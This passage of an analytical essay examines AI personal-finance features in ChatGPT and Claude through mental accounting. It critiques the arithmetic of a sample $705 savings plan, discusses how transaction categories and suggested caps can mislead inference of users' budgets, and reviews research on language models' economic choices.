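Anthropic began testing a similar feature for its chatbot, Claude, in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026), Claude also has read-only access and can see balances, credit limits, account names and up to two years of transactions. Google's Gemini can analyse spending through Google Wallet, as Keverenge (2026) notes in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*.

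An account's name can give Claude a clue to what the money is for, as when the woman who inherited $40,000 keeps it in an account named "Education". But many people keep several mental accounts in one bank account. In Anthropic's example, a user asks what she will have left before payday, and Claude subtracts four upcoming payments from her checking balance and answers $1,393.22. If she has set aside $600 of that for a friend's wedding, she has only $793.22 to spend, but her bank data don't show that the $600 is reserved.

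ChatGPT can save what users say about their money as "financial memories". One of OpenAI's examples is a user who wants to keep at least a certain amount in checking. The user has described a mental account in their own words, which is better evidence than anything a model could infer from their balance.

OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to help people act on its advice. For example, a user could get a credit card recommendation, check her chances of approval and apply, all within ChatGPT. The card might then become an extra budget, as the unrequested store cards did in Israel.

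Shopping agents could go further by making purchases based on an inferred budget. Gulf News' *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to manage your money and bank accounts* reports that OpenAI has connected ChatGPT to apps such as Uber and DoorDash. A news item beside MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Financial Accounts for Budgeting Advice* says that OpenAI also launched Dots, always-on agents with a web browser, in September 2026. An agent that can browse a shop does not necessarily have permission to pay. But if a user grants that permission, the agent can act on a wrong guess about her budget and buy something before she can correct it.

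### A plan to save $705 a month

OpenAI's launch page includes a sample conversation in which a user asks for help saving "a little bit more in the next few months". ChatGPT replies with her spending from 1 February to 9 May and a limit for most categories. The company uses this example to illustrate a good answer, so it doesn't show how well ChatGPT usually does.

The first, third and last columns of figures below come from the answer. The other two convert the 98 days of spending to an average month and subtract the limit.

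| Category | Spent in 98 days | Average month | Proposed limit | Saving if spending is even | Saving in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining and drinks | $1,620 | $503 | $450 a month | $53 | $200 |
| Shopping | $1,250 | $388 | $300 a month | $88 | $200 |
| Transportation | $1,450 | $450 | $400 a month | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries and household | $2,150 | $667 | $125–150 a week | $15–124 | $125 |
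| Subscriptions and bills | $420 | $130 | Cancel one or two | $30 | $30 |
| Total | $6,890 | $2,139 | | $236–345 | $705 |

The limits would save at most about half of what the plan promises. Even if the user had spent nothing in May, she would have averaged $540 a month on dining, and the cap would save $90 rather than $200. A cap saves more when spending is uneven, because it cuts only the expensive months. But for a $450 cap to save $200 a month, her monthly dining spending would have to alternate between something like $156 and $850. The answer gives only the total, so she can't check this.

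The plan also counts some savings twice. It calls for replacing restaurant meals with groceries while spending less on groceries, and counts both savings in full. It includes an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings. If she has no other money to spare, she would be $155 to $264 short every month, even if she kept to every limit. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now wants access to your bank account* repeated the $705 figure as savings potential "based on real transaction data".

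The totals follow from the transactions if the categories are right, but they don't show that these categories are her "biggest flexible spending levers", as ChatGPT calls them. A category is flexible if she would lose little by spending less on it. In a single-purse model, the last dollar is worth the same to her in every category, so she has no reason to cut restaurants first. If she has the invented household's logarithmic utility, then to save more, she should cut every adjustable category by the same percentage. The plan instead cuts shopping by 23% and dining by 10%, while describing her shopping as "not extreme".

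ChatGPT's choice of targets may come more from common budgeting advice than from her data. OpenAI also published ChatGPT's answer to the same request with no accounts connected, and that answer already recommended cutting takeaways, subscriptions and impulse purchases. With her transactions, ChatGPT gave amounts and added transport and groceries to the list. Cutting takeaways first may suit many people, but she might love restaurants and care little about clothes.

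ChatGPT also assumes that she spends more than she means to. It describes dining as an easy place for spending to "drift" and tells her to wait 24 hours before buying anything over $75. Her wish to save more is some evidence for this, but she might be happy with her past spending and have a new goal. The size of the goal is another assumption. She asked for "a little bit more", and ChatGPT set a target of $500 to $750 a month, about a quarter to a third of all the spending in the table.

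Finally, if she accepts the answer, she will have separate budgets for dining, shopping, transport and groceries, which she may never have had before. The grocery limit is weekly and the others are monthly, so if she follows it strictly, she can't use money left over from one week for a big shop the next.

OpenAI has published scores from its internal finance benchmark, which measures something broader than preference inference. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the feature's default model at launch, scored 79 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. The score combines accuracy with experts' grades for quality, and OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals on the evaluation. An expert could reasonably give a high grade to advice that suits most people with the same spending as the user but doesn't suit the user. To test preference inference separately, OpenAI could ask users privately which spending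 they would least mind giving up, then check whether ChatGPT picks the same categories.

### Whose categories?

Software usually categorizes a purchase by where it was made, though the buyer may categorize it by purpose. A birthday present from a supermarket, for example, looks like groceries. In OpenAI's sample, household goods appear under both "groceries and household" and "shopping", so a trip to Target for detergent could count against either limit. OpenAI warns that reimbursements can distort the totals. If a user pays $120 for a group dinner and her friends send her $90, she has spent $30 on dining, but her dashboard may show $120.

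Merchant categories also hide the difference between ordinary and exceptional purchases. Sussman and Alter found that people overspend on each exceptional purchase, and that many of the largest expenses are exceptional. Suppose $300 of the sample user's $1,620 went on a birthday party. Her ordinary dining then averages about $410 a month, which is below the $450 cap. The cap would save her nothing in an ordinary month and would restrict what she could spend on the next party.

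Asking people for their own categories helps, but they don't always apply them consistently. Cheema and Soman (2006), in *Malleable Mental Accounting*, found that people are more likely to buy something that could belong to more than one account, because they can pick the account that justifies it. In WashU's *How people trick themselves into overspending* (2005), Cheema gives the example of tax refunds, which people often think of as free money and assign to whichever account justifies a holiday or a nice dinner.

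ChatGPT lets users reclassify transactions and can remember their corrections, which can make it easier to charge a purchase to whichever budget has room. Suppose a user has $20 left in her dining budget, takes a friend out for a $70 birthday dinner and then moves it to "gifts". The dinner may really have been a gift, or she may have wanted the dinner and looked for a category with money left. One correction isn't enough to tell which. If she moves dinners to "gifts" only in months when her dining money has run out, the second explanation becomes more likely, and the assistant shouldn't infer from her corrections that she increasingly likes giving presents.

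Some tools let an assistant change a user's spending categories. Anthropic's *PocketSmith Complete Access* lists tools with which Claude can create and delete categories in a budgeting app and write rules for sorting transactions. Financial IT's *Era Becomes the First Personal Finance Connector in Anthropic's Claude Directory* includes a similar claim from Era that its connector lets Claude design categories from a user's spending and apply them to past transactions. New categories may make the record easier to read, but if the software overwrites the old ones, it may destroy evidence of how the user divided her money before using the assistant.

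### When a suggested cap becomes evidence

If the sample user accepts the $450 cap and keeps to it, her dining spending falls by about 10%. A model that later sees only her transactions will infer that she likes restaurants less than she used to. If it then proposes another 10% cut every three months and she keeps to each new limit, her cap falls from $450 to about $405, $365 and $328 within a year of her first request. Each time, her spending seems to confirm the model's previous estimate.

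Keeping a record of the cap prevents this. An assistant that has the cap's start date can treat a $450 month as evidence that she would have spent at least $450 without the cap, and base its estimate of her tastes on the months before. Her bank can't do this if she set the cap with ChatGPT, because the bank's transaction data shows only that she has started to eat out less.

Splitting money into more accounts may also affect spending before any limit is reached. *Splurging after reaching your goal* reports that people's spending on non-essentials can depend on whether they draw on an account they have already used or an untouched one.

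The caps can also enter training data through conversations. Engadget's *Now Claude can help with your finances too* reports that OpenAI applies a user's existing data settings to its finance feature, so it can train its models on her conversations unless she opts out. Anthropic doesn't train its models on conversations in Claude's finance hub.

### How language models make and interpret choices

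Research on language models and money has mostly tested how the models themselves choose. These tests are directly relevant to an agent that shops for someone, but they provide only indirect evidence of how well an assistant understands its user.

Two papers from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. *Can LLMs Mimic Human-Like Mental Accounting and Behavioral Biases?*, by Leng, tested models in four languages and found loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) in Spanish and French but not in English or Chinese. Ryan Liu and co-authors studied how models interpret people and reported their finding in the title, *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. An assistant with this tendency would probably conclude that the woman who never eats out after the 20th doesn't want another dinner out.

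Later experiments also found that models' own choices were often more consistent than people's. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models divide 100 points between two accounts 25 times. The accounts had different rates of return, and the models were told that only one, picked at random, would pay out. The choices were scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means they pass GARP. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged 1.000, while the averages for people in similar experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980. Telling the models to act as someone of a particular age, education or occupation did not significantly change their scores. If a company tests its budgeting advice on simulated customers, those customers may therefore be more consistent than real ones.

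Other biases are easier to induce. In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, Yee and Sharma found that four models gave losses 1.12 to 1.90 times as much weight as gains, compared with a human benchmark of 2.25. Assigning the models behavioural profiles moved them towards human patterns. *Money Illusion in Large Language Models* tested whether six newer models, including GPT-5.1, judge a sum by its face value or by what it can buy. They usually went by what it can buy, but their answers were more often like people's when a question was subjective.

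The closest evidence on shopping agents comes from *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), which asked 12 models to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one, and varied the description of the situation. In one comparison, the buyer paid with either a gift card or a checking account and could keep any unspent balance either way, so the source shouldn't matter if money is fungible. The gift card raised the share of expensive choices by 36%. This was the smallest of the five effects the paper tested. Describing the purchase as a treat raised the share by 248%. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced these effects.

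People also tend to choose better products in such situations. According to the theory Sun and colleagues tested, this is because people pay more attention to quality and less to price. The models often reached the same choices differently. In the ten models where the researchers could measure this, only 26% of the combinations of model and situation showed both changes. An agent might therefore choose the same jam as its user at today's prices but a different one after a price rise. But the comparison with people is indirect, because Sun and colleagues relied on theory and earlier studies instead of giving people the same questions.

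These results also complicate inferring people's tastes from purchases. If an agent buys the expensive jam because its user gave it a gift card, the purchase reflects how the model responds to gift cards, and the user might have bought the cheap jam. None of these experiments gave a model a real person's transactions and checked its conclusions against what that person said about her budgets.

### A procedure for assistants and agents

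The following procedure is the author's own synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Record the source of each sum and the card, voucher or account that paid for each purchase. Keep the merchant's original description, and note when any cap began and who suggested it.
2. When spending repeatedly stops at the same amount, treat this as a possible preference, constraint or bias until evidence from outside the record favours one of them.
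3. Work out what advice each reading implies, and ask the user if the answers differ.
4. Never use money from one of the user's accounts for the purpose of another without her consent.

An assistant can handle many requests without asking a user why she set a budget limit. If she can get the same car insurance for $20 a month less, she should probably switch whether her restaurant limit is a preference, a constraint or a mistake. The reason for the limit matters when the assistant is about to suggest raising it.

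The Bakers and the Coles show how much a question can be worth. Removing the $200 limit would make the Coles about $28 a month better off, but it would make the Bakers $18 a month worse off if they would spend $450 without it. An assistant that thinks the two are equally likely gains an average of $5 a month by telling the household to remove the limit. If it asks first, and only the Coles remove the limit, the average gain is $14, so the question is worth $9 a month. If the assistant is 90% sure the household is the Coles, the question is worth only $1.80 a month, which might not justify interrupting them. These figures assume the household understands what the limit costs it, so the assistant has to explain that when it asks.

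The assistant should store the user's answer with a date and, if possible, a reason. "Keep at least $2,000 in checking" may make sense for a freelancer with irregular pay but be pointless once she has a salary. An assistant that keeps the instruction forever could leave her in the same position as the Coles.

When an agent can make payments, the fourth rule applies to its choice of card as well as to transfers between accounts. Suppose a user keeps one card for the household and another for fun. An agent that buys her groceries with whichever card earns more points could use up her fun money without transferring any money between accounts. She could avoid this by giving it standing permission to spend up to $150 a week on groceries from the household card. If a week's groceries come to $170, the agent should ask where the other $20 should come from, even if the fun card could easily cover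 it.
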